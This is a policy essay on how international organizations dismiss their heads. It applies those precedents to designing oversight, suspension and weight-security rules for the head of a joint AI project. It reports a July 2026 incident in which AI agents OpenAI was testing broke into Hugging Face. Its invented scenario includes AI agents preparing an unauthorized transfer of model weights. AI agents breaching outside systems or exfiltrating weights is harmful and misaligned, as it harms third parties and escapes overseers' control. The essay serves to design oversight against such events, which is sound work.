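Under Article 97 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter XV*), the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. The article has no provision for ending the appointment early, and the IAEA and OPCW treaties have none for their directors-general.

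Other charters allow removal at will. The IMF's Managing Director "shall cease to hold office when the Executive Board so decides", and the World Bank's articles use almost the same words for its President. CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) also require no grounds, but two-thirds of all members must vote for dismissal.

The European Central Bank and the International Criminal Court allow removal only for cause.

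| Organization | Grounds | Who decides | Majority | Hearing in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | No clause | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| IAEA | No clause | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| OPCW | No clause | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| IMF | None needed | Executive Board | More than half of the weighted votes cast | No |
| World Bank | None needed | Executive Directors | More than half of the weighted votes cast | No |
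| CERN | None needed | Council | Two-thirds of all members | No |
| ESA | None needed | Council | Two-thirds of all members | No |
| European Central Bank | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | EU Court of Justice, if the bank applies | Judges decide | Yes, in court |
| International Criminal Court (prosecutor) | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job | Assembly of States Parties | More than half of all members | Yes |

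CERN and ESA protect their heads from dismissal by requiring a high voting threshold, while the central bank and the criminal court allow dismissal only on stated grounds. The IMF and the World Bank have neither protection, so their heads depend most directly on keeping a majority.

None of these dismissal clauses covers suspension, which members may need while they examine a complaint. Some newer charters allow it. The council of the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden, can suspend or dismiss the Director-General by a qualified majority.

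### Why drafters leave the clause out

Negotiators may avoid discussing dismissal because it is awkward to plan for a bad director before anyone has the job. They may think that a short term makes dismissal unnecessary. Or they may deliberately omit a dismissal clause so that governments cannot use it to threaten the director.

The drafters of the UN Charter knew that such clauses existed. Many of the governments that met at San Francisco in 1945 had agreed at Bretton Woods a year earlier that the heads of the IMF and the World Bank could be removed at will. In December 1946 the General Assembly approved a constitution for the new International Refugee Organization that included a dismissal clause. Its Executive Committee could relieve the Director-General for bad conduct by a two-thirds vote, if the full membership later confirmed the decision. The Director-General's contract also had to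 allow either side to end it with six months' notice.

The records of the San Francisco conference deal more with the length of the term than with dismissal. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals, the great powers' 1944 draft, would have had the UN Charter specify the Secretary-General's term. In a House of Lords debate in June 1945, one speaker understood that the conference was considering three years, with reappointment allowed (UK Parliament, 1945). But the final Charter sets no term, so its drafters can hardly have relied on a short one to make dismissal unnecessary.

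According to the UN's own study of how Article 97 had worked, some delegates told the Assembly in 1950 that the conference had left the term of office out of the Charter so that a veto could not prevent a Secretary-General's re-election. This explanation suited them, because they wanted to keep Trygve Lie in office and the Soviet Union had just vetoed his reappointment.

*Dag Hammarskjold and U Thant* (Nayar, 1974) describes another decision with a similar purpose. The San Francisco conference rejected a proposal to appoint deputy secretaries-general in the same way as the Secretary-General, partly because this would have let the great powers dominate the Secretariat. The records give some support to the third explanation, that the drafters wanted to protect the head's independence, but only indirectly, since both decisions concerned other rules. The first explanation is also hard to rule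 out, because negotiators who avoid a subject leave little record of it.

Later drafters may have left out a dismissal clause because they copied the Charter, which has none. The independence rule in the OPCW's treaty, for example, forbids officials any action that "might reflect on their positions as international officers", a phrase taken almost word for word from Article 100 of the Charter.

### Does the power to appoint include the power to dismiss?

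Some national courts have held that whoever appoints an official can normally also remove them. The US Supreme Court said so in 1839, in *Ex parte Hennen*, a case about a court clerk. The clerk had no fixed term, and the judges did not want such officials to hold their posts for life. This reasoning is less persuasive for the head of an international organization, whose term will end anyway.

A better argument relies on necessity. In 1949 the International Court of Justice accepted that the UN has powers its Charter does not mention if they are essential to its duties. An organization might be unable to do its work if it could not remove a head who was taking bribes or had become too ill to serve. The OPCW used a version of this argument against José Bustani, claiming that the members' lack of confidence in him endangered its work. But the argument is weaker for lost confidence, because members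 can usually work longer with a head they distrust than with one who is corrupt or incapacitated.

According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, Bustani argued that the treaty let the Conference appoint a Director-General and renew the term but did not mention dismissal, so its drafters had not meant to allow it except for a criminal or nearly criminal offence. He also argued that the Conference could not dismiss him without a recommendation from the Executive Council, just as it needed one to appoint a Director-General. The judges did not rule on this second argument.

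A UN Secretary-General's removal could depend on whether dismissal has to follow the same steps as appointment. If it does, the Security Council must recommend the dismissal first. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Issues emerging with respect to the 2026 appointment of the next Secretary-General*, treat a recommendation on the post like any other substantive decision, so one permanent member could veto the dismissal. If the General Assembly can act alone, a simple majority might be enough, since that is normally all it needs for an appointment.

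The Assembly acted alone in 1950, but to keep a Secretary-General rather than remove one. When the Security Council could not agree on a recommendation, the Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to continue Lie in office for three years. Supporters argued that the Assembly's power to appoint him included the right to modify his tenure. The Soviet Union and its allies replied that an extension was a reappointment, which required the Council's recommendation, and said they would not recognise him.

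If the Assembly can lengthen a Secretary-General's term by itself, it can arguably shorten one too, though no Assembly has tried. A hostile majority could therefore have used the argument made by Lie's supporters against a later Secretary-General, whom the Soviet argument would have protected.

The Tribunal's ruling for Bustani in effect adds a removal-for-cause clause to a treaty that has none. This is a reasonable compromise between his argument and the OPCW's, but it does not settle the law for every organization.

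The Tribunal can hear cases only against organizations that have accepted its jurisdiction. The IAEA, the WHO and CERN have done so, but the UN, the IMF and the World Bank have their own tribunals. In Bustani's case, the judges decided only what the OPCW owed him, and did not have to decide who had lawfully led the organization since April 2002.

Other tribunals could still adopt the same reasoning. *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals* (Thévenot-Werner, 2026) argues that these tribunals have at least an implicit power to apply general principles of law, which bind international organizations. The Bustani ruling rested partly on such principles. A dismissed head of the IAEA would probably have the strongest claim to the same treatment, because the IAEA's statute has the same gap and the same tribunal would hear the case.

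### Removal by a court

European governments appoint the president of the European Central Bank and the five other members of its Executive Board but cannot dismiss them. Under Article 11.4 of the bank's statute, only the EU Court of Justice can remove a member, by ordering compulsory retirement. Only the Executive Board or the bank's Governing Council can apply to the Court for such an order. The Governing Council consists of the Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks.

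A government that dislikes the bank's interest rates therefore cannot threaten its president with dismissal. The president's colleagues, who see the work closely, decide whether to bring a case, and judges then rule on it. But colleagues may be reluctant to accuse a president who chairs both bodies, and a government with good evidence of misconduct can only pass it on to them. Neither body is known to have brought such a case, so nobody knows how long one would take.

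States can dismiss their own national central bank governors, but only on the same two grounds. The governor or the European Central Bank can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

This rule was tested in 2018, when Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe. The bureau released him on bail and barred him from carrying out his duties. He and the European Central Bank challenged the ban before the Court. Latvia argued that a temporary ban during a criminal investigation was not a removal from office, so the Court had no power to review it.

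The judges disagreed in February 2019, reasoning that if temporary bans escaped review, a government could use one to put pressure on a governor without formally dismissing him. They annulled the ban, a year after the bureau had imposed it, because Latvia had not given the Court enough evidence of serious misconduct. The criminal case continued, and a court in Riga convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. He appealed. The Court of Justice could judge only the evidence that Latvia had chosen to show it, so the conviction does not show that its ruling was wrong.

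The ruling covers only governors of EU central banks. But its reasoning about temporary bans would also apply to any charter that protects the head of a treaty body from dismissal while letting members suspend that person without giving grounds.

### Winning money or the job back

A senior official who wins in court often gets money instead of the old job back. Bustani's case ended that way, and a February 2026 ruling on two former deputy heads of the World Trade Organization (WTO) seems to fit the pattern. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who became the WTO's Director-General in March 2021, told the deputies she had inherited that she would not keep them. She offered to pay them until June, but their terms ran until the end of September.

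Two of them, Frederick Agah of Nigeria and Karl Brauner of Germany, took the WTO to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The judges held that Okonjo-Iweala had ended their contracts because of the WTO's needs, a ground that its staff rules allowed, and that those rules therefore entitled them to compensation. They ordered the WTO to pay each man three months' salary. They did not find that she had lacked the power to dismiss the deputies.

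The case is weak evidence that senior officials cannot get their jobs back, because neither man asked to be reinstated. Their terms would have ended more than four years before the ruling. That delay is stronger evidence, because a tribunal that takes several years can rarely restore someone to a post with a four- or five-year term.

Lower-ranking staff can also end up with money instead of their jobs. In November 2026 the tribunal of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, ruled for Abdel Rahman Abu Awad, a teacher the agency had dismissed over unproven Israeli allegations. It ordered the agency to cancel the dismissal or pay him a year's salary, plus $5,000 for moral harm, according to Arab News' *Why did the UN sack Palestinian UNRWA staff*.

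The ILO Administrative Tribunal sometimes orders organizations to reinstate people. In 2017 it told the European Patent Office to reinstate Patrick Corcoran, a judge on one of its appeal boards, according to The Register's *Euro Patent Office commanded to reinstate 'Nazi judge' it attacked* (2017). The Office's president, Benoît Battistelli, had pushed for Corcoran's suspension over anonymous messages, one of which implied that Battistelli was trying to buy delegates' votes with hospitality. The Tribunal criticized Battistelli for acting despite a conflict of interest, and the Office's governing council for not passing the matter to the next most senior official.

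Corcoran's return was easier to arrange than a Director-General's would be, because he was one of many appeal judges and the Office had only suspended him. An organization has just one head, so reinstating a dismissed Director-General would usually mean removing a successor who had done nothing wrong.

### Resigning before the vote

Members who can remove a head at will may not have to do so. Paul Wolfowitz became President of the World Bank in 2005. His partner, Shaha Riza, already worked there, and the Bank's rules did not let her work under him. Wolfowitz directed the terms of her secondment to the US State Department, including a pay rise from about $133,000 to $180,000.

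The terms became public in the spring of 2007, and the Bank's staff association called on Wolfowitz to resign. He apologized but said he had acted on advice from the board's ethics committee. A group of executive directors investigated and concluded in May that he had broken the Bank's rules and his own contract. He answered the findings in writing and in person before the full board.

The directors could have dismissed him at once, without finding any misconduct. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, supported him for most of the dispute, but it had about 16 per cent of the votes and could not veto a dismissal. European governments wanted him to go. But a vote to dismiss the Bank's American president would have been an open defeat for the United States, so the directors negotiated instead.

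On 17 May Wolfowitz announced that he would leave at the end of June. In return, the directors issued a statement accepting his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith. The statement was hard to reconcile with their own investigators' findings, but it ended the dispute about five weeks after the staff association's call. The United States then nominated another American, Robert Zoellick, who took over on 1 July.

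The directors had a strong position in these talks because they had the power to dismiss Wolfowitz, and he could expect to lose a vote. Such a power does not always lead to a resignation. Mauricio Claver-Carone faced a similar clause at the Inter-American Development Bank in 2022 but did not resign, and the governors voted to remove him.

Heads also resign where the charter has no dismissal clause, as Lie did at the UN. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, refused to resign when the Soviet Union demanded it in 1960, telling the Assembly he would stay as long as the other members wished. He was able to refuse because most governments still supported him, support that Wolfowitz could not count on.

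## Hiring, supervising and dismissing the head of a joint AI project

Proposals for joint AI projects cover computing power, membership and funding in far more detail than the role of the person in charge. One proposal leaves the rules for appointing and dismissing the head to the founding states, and another doesn't include a head. These gaps matter because the head could control systems that the members cannot easily take back.

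### What the proposals say about the head

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a board with one political representative from each member state. The board would appoint an Executive Director and, if necessary, replace that person. It would receive quarterly reports and decide strategy but stay out of daily operations. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes partly weighted by each state's investment. The plan does not specify whether replacing the director is a major decision, or whether the board would need grounds to do so.

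Under this plan, the Executive Director could appoint and dismiss the other four directors, including the Director of Security, who guards the model weights. The Director of Security would therefore owe the job to the person best placed to misuse the weights. At CERN, the Council has to approve such appointments and dismissals.

Two boards of independent experts would partly make up for this by auditing the project and reporting directly to the member states. One of them would also draft a plan for adding new checks as the models become more capable. But in one passage, Petropoulos and colleagues require the Executive Director to approve that plan, which would let the Director delay limits on their own power.

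*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized AI powers outside the United States and China. It recommends that member states oversee the project but give its appointed leaders "operational autonomy", because slow consensus has held back some earlier joint projects. It leaves the rules for appointing and dismissing those leaders to the founding states.

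*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) treats Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for governing a joint laboratory. This comparison suggests a head whose first duty, unlike that of CERN's head, is to keep dangerous material from getting out.

The philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. The treaty does not provide for an executive head. The member states would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI).

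Governments would therefore choose the company, and the company's board would choose its chief executive. If the members lost confidence in the chief executive, they could only press the board to dismiss that person or try to end the contract. OpenAI's own board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the decision stick, and governments outside a company would have even less influence over its staff. The contract could give members a say in who leads the project inside the company and let them demand a replacement.

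MacAskill based his plan on Intelsat, which several Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that an American company, COMSAT, managed the network for the first 15 years. The permanent agreements of 1973 transferred management to Intelsat itself.

Those agreements created the post of Director General. Under *Article XI*, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces on its website, the Board of Governors appointed the Director General, subject to confirmation by the Assembly of member states, and could remove the Director General for cause without asking the Assembly. The Director General had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so a project can have its own head and still hire companies.

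MacAskill's treaty is also interim. The members would have up to five years after the development of AGI, or until 2045 if that came first, to agree on a permanent arrangement. If they waited until then to decide on a head, they would have no head of their own while the company built its most powerful systems.

### What 52 per cent of the votes can do

In MacAskill's plan, the United States holds 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models themselves. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies' shares carry no votes.

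Most decisions need a simple majority. MacAskill lists the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, including the choice of company, the release of a model's weights and amendments to the treaty, but hiring or dismissing a head is not on the list. If the members created such a post without adding these decisions to the list, the United States could hire and dismiss the head without any other member's vote.

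Adding the head to the list might not stop the United States from choosing the first head by itself. Before anyone buys the last 23 per cent of the equity, countries hold only 77 points. If the members count only those points, the United States has 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is more than two-thirds. It could also choose a later head by itself if companies bought at least 22 of the other 23 points.

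MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement. The table shows how much difference the requirement makes. The last two rows assume that countries buy all the remaining equity, that every country's shares carry votes, and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares.

| Rule for hiring or dismissing the head | Smallest group that can decide | Who can block |
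|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | United States alone | United States alone |
| Two-thirds of votes, before outside sales | United States alone | United States alone |
| Two-thirds of votes, after all sales | United States and others with 14.7 points | United States alone, or others with more than 33.3 points |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders, after all sales | United States, five other founders and outside members with 5.3 points | United States alone, any four founders, or others with more than 33.3 points |

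The founders' test stops the United States from hiring or dismissing a head alone. But under all four rules, the United States can still keep a head in office when all the other members want a change, because together they never have more than 48 per cent of the votes.

The United States has accepted limits of this kind before. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but 14 kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. This precedent is encouraging, but the United States wanted Intelsat largely to win goodwill abroad during the Cold War, and it might bargain harder over a technology with more important military uses.

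### Why this head is harder to supervise

The head of an AI project might be able to copy the model weights in secret, whereas a Director-General of CERN cannot take the accelerator to another country. The copy would work as well as the original for anyone with enough computers, so the danger is greatest if the head also controls the computers or has an ally who owns a data centre.

MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights, if that is technically feasible, so that six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can unlock them. In a footnote to another version of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. Software chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, then gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing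 about it from theirs.

This would protect stored copies from a head acting alone. But a computer normally has to unlock the weights to run the model, and someone with enough access could copy them then. Four founders could also lock the others out by withholding their points.

MacAskill would also give leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut down the data centres, though he doubts that the United States would accept this. Alternatively, each founding state could own some of the processors and be able to destroy them. Either arrangement would give the members a last resort against a head who refused to leave, but a state that wanted to protect the head could threaten to use it too.

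The staff are another check on the head, who would normally need their help to act against the members. This check weakens as AI systems do more of the staff's work. MacAskill therefore proposes that the members set limits on how a model behaves, partly to keep it from being loyal to a single country or person.

The governing body will also know less than the head, and the head may know less than the engineers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed a reporting system for a project run by the US government. Technical teams would report regularly, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever they increased effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) by a set amount, or found that a model had a capability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the board, the auditors and a separate risk team, so the project's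 managers could not decide alone who saw them.

Regular reviews are too slow for some incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

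OpenAI discovered this attack nine days after it began. ITER reviews its management every two years, and even a quarterly report could come months too late. The CERN Council normally gives ten days' notice of an extraordinary session, so on its usual timetable it could not have met before OpenAI worked out what had happened.

More frequent meetings alone would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI's own staff did not know sooner. The members would need people inside the project who can read the system's records and stop the work without waiting for the governing body. Reviews like ITER's would still help with problems that develop slowly, such as poor hiring or an unrealistic schedule.

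### A strong head or a closely held one

Supporters of giving the head more power can point to ITER, where Bernard Bigot asked for more authority before taking the job. Abecassis and colleagues fear that a partnership that makes decisions slowly would fall behind American and Chinese developers. Petropoulos and colleagues think the project can work efficiently only if the Executive Director is able to assemble a team. MacAskill wants strong checks but warns that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence and even to humans losing control of AI.

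Others worry more about what a head might do with so much power. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority vote by a board of technical experts before the first and second stages of a model's training, before staff use the model internally, and before it receives wider access to data or other systems. If a governing body of nine states took these votes under a two-thirds rule, any four could stop the work at each point, and the head would find it very difficult to keep to a schedule.

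A charter can satisfy both sides on many questions. A head needs freedom to hire researchers, choose methods and move money between teams. None of this requires the power to single-handedly copy the model weights, dismiss the chief of security or decide what outside evaluators see.

The two sides still disagree about who should decide whether to train or use a more powerful model. The case for close control is stronger here, because the members can make up for some lost time but may never recover a stolen model. That case is weaker if a less careful rival is only a few months behind, since waiting could then be more dangerous than going ahead.

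### Choosing the head

A project with nine founding states could copy CERN's search procedure. Security checks would be the main difficulty. Each government would want to vet the candidates, and any government could use secret intelligence to block one without explaining why. A joint vetting team could limit this, but only if governments were willing to share what they knew. Pay might also deter good candidates. Petropoulos and colleagues note that public bodies often have rigid salaries, and many qualified people will be working for private AI companies.

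The members could require a candidate for head to win two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Intelsat's early rules support requiring the largest member to win over some of the others. But four founders could block every candidate, and the IAEA's long contest in 2009 shows that such a minority can hold out. The WHO avoids deadlock by lowering the majority required in later ballots. Lowering it to half the votes here would let the United States decide again, so it would be safer to lower only the number of founders required, from six to five.

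The head could serve a single nonrenewable term of five years, which the studies of European human rights judges support. But five years is a long time in AI to keep a head who is honest but not up to the job. The members could reserve the right to end the term early, with compensation, if an outside assessment was critical and the same majority that appointed the head agreed. The ILO Administrative Tribunal might object, given its ruling for José Bustani, but an express clause in the head's contract would make early removal easier to defend.

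### Watching the head

Outside evaluators could work inside the project every day, with access to its models, records and staff. ITER's independent Management Assessor is a precedent. But evaluators who stay for years may come to see problems as the staff do, or hope the project will hire them. They also give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. Replacing a third of them each year would help keep them independent but increase the espionage risk, because more people would learn the project's secrets.

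Staff also need a way to report concerns without going through the head, and it should be more reliable than the disappearing email Ilya Sutskever used at OpenAI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the US nuclear regulator. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine the complaint. The employee could remain anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and could appeal.

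A rival of the head could misuse this channel by repeating rumours, or a government could have its nationals file complaints. The panel should therefore look for documents and first-hand witnesses before the members act on a complaint.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department now runs drills that aim to deliver such messages in under ten minutes.

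She would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once, as Toyota workers can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She admits that someone could use this power for sabotage, but requiring senior approval after the first hour should limit the damage.

### Suspending the head

Five of the nine founding states could have the power to suspend the head on full pay for up to 72 hours, and six could extend the suspension to 30 days. Each state would have one vote, so the United States could not protect the head by itself. Three outside judges would hold a hearing before the suspension ended. If they found serious misconduct, six founding states could dismiss the head.

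Karim Khan's long voluntary leave from the International Criminal Court shows why members need the power to suspend the head. The danger, as in the case of Latvia's central bank governor, is that governments could use suspension to pressure a head they disliked. Members should therefore have to state a specific ground, and the evaluators should confirm that there is some evidence for it. Members should not be able to suspend the head twice on the same evidence.

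The United States might refuse to join a project whose head the other founders could dismiss against its wishes. It might be more willing to accept the 72-hour rule alone. The rule would give the members time to secure the weights, but the United States could still bring the head back afterwards by vetoing the dismissal.

The charter should also name the acting head in advance. Intelsat's Board designated a senior officer to take over all the Director General's powers during an absence or vacancy, and Interpol had a replacement ready when Meng Hongwei disappeared. A deputy may be too loyal to the head to take over, as Mira Murati's support for Altman's return showed, or may want the job and encourage complaints against the head. The governing body should choose the deputy itself, ask for a written commitment to serve as acting head if the head is suspended, and bar the deputy from standing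 in the next election. Some good deputies would turn down the post on those terms.

The acting head has to take control of the systems the same day. The best argument for this speed is that a head could be detained, as Meng was. Two security officers from different countries would close the suspended head's accounts, disable any security keys and stop AI agents running under that person's authority. They would then activate the credentials they had prepared for the acting head.

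No organization described here has had to transfer such powerful access under these conditions. The transfer would not erase copies that the head had already made, and it would give the security officers great power for a few hours. Requiring two officers for every step reduces the risk of abuse but makes the transfer slower. Regular drills could show whether the transfer works without interrupting important systems.

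### An invented dismissal, hour by hour

At 8:00 on a Monday, an engineer notices that someone is copying the weights of the project's newest model to an unapproved data centre in the head's home country. The records show that the head's security key authorized the transfer. The engineer sends an urgent warning, which reaches the evaluators, the chair of the governing body and an on-call official in each founding state by 8:10.

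At 8:15 the duty officer stops the transfer without asking the head. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this officer away from the model so that it could not persuade the officer to let the work continue.

The evaluators report to the founders at 9:15 that the records seem genuine and about a third of the weights have left the building. The evaluators cannot tell whether the head used the key or someone stole it. At 9:30 the head tells the founders by secure video that a cyberattack seemed likely and there was no time to ask before making a backup.

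The founders vote at 10:30. Six support suspending the head, the head's home state and one ally oppose it, and one government has not yet reached its minister. The motion passes because it needs only five votes. If the project had used MacAskill's simple majority rule, the result would have depended on how the United States voted.

By 11:15 the security officers have closed the head's accounts and the deputy has taken over. The officers also find and stop two AI agents working under the head's authority, one of which was preparing a second transfer. The head keeps a salary, a lawyer and supervised access to documents needed to prepare a defence.

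At noon the deputy and the chair tell the staff that the members have suspended the head over an unapproved transfer and that nobody has yet found misconduct. OpenAI's directors told their employees far less in 2023. Some researchers still threaten to leave, and at 15:00 the home state warns that it may recall its nationals. The charter gives the project no power to make them stay, so the deputy spends the afternoon moving urgent work to other teams.

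On Tuesday morning the home state admits inspectors to the data centre. They delete the partial copy, which is of little use by itself, but they cannot prove that nobody made another. If the transfer had finished before the engineer noticed it, the home state could have had a working model by then, and the suspension would have come too late.

On Wednesday evening, about 60 hours after the warning, seven founders vote to extend the suspension to 30 days. The judges hear the case on day 20. The security service had warned of a possible attack, which supports part of the head's account, but messages show that the head had planned the transfer a week before the warning and hidden it from the chief of security. The judges find serious misconduct, but they do not find that the head meant to give the model to the home state.

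The founders dismiss the head on day 26 by seven votes to one, with one abstention. The deputy remains in charge while a search committee looks for a successor. If the judges had accepted the head's explanation, the head would have returned with new credentials and might have worked again with the engineer who raised the alarm and six governments that voted for the suspension.
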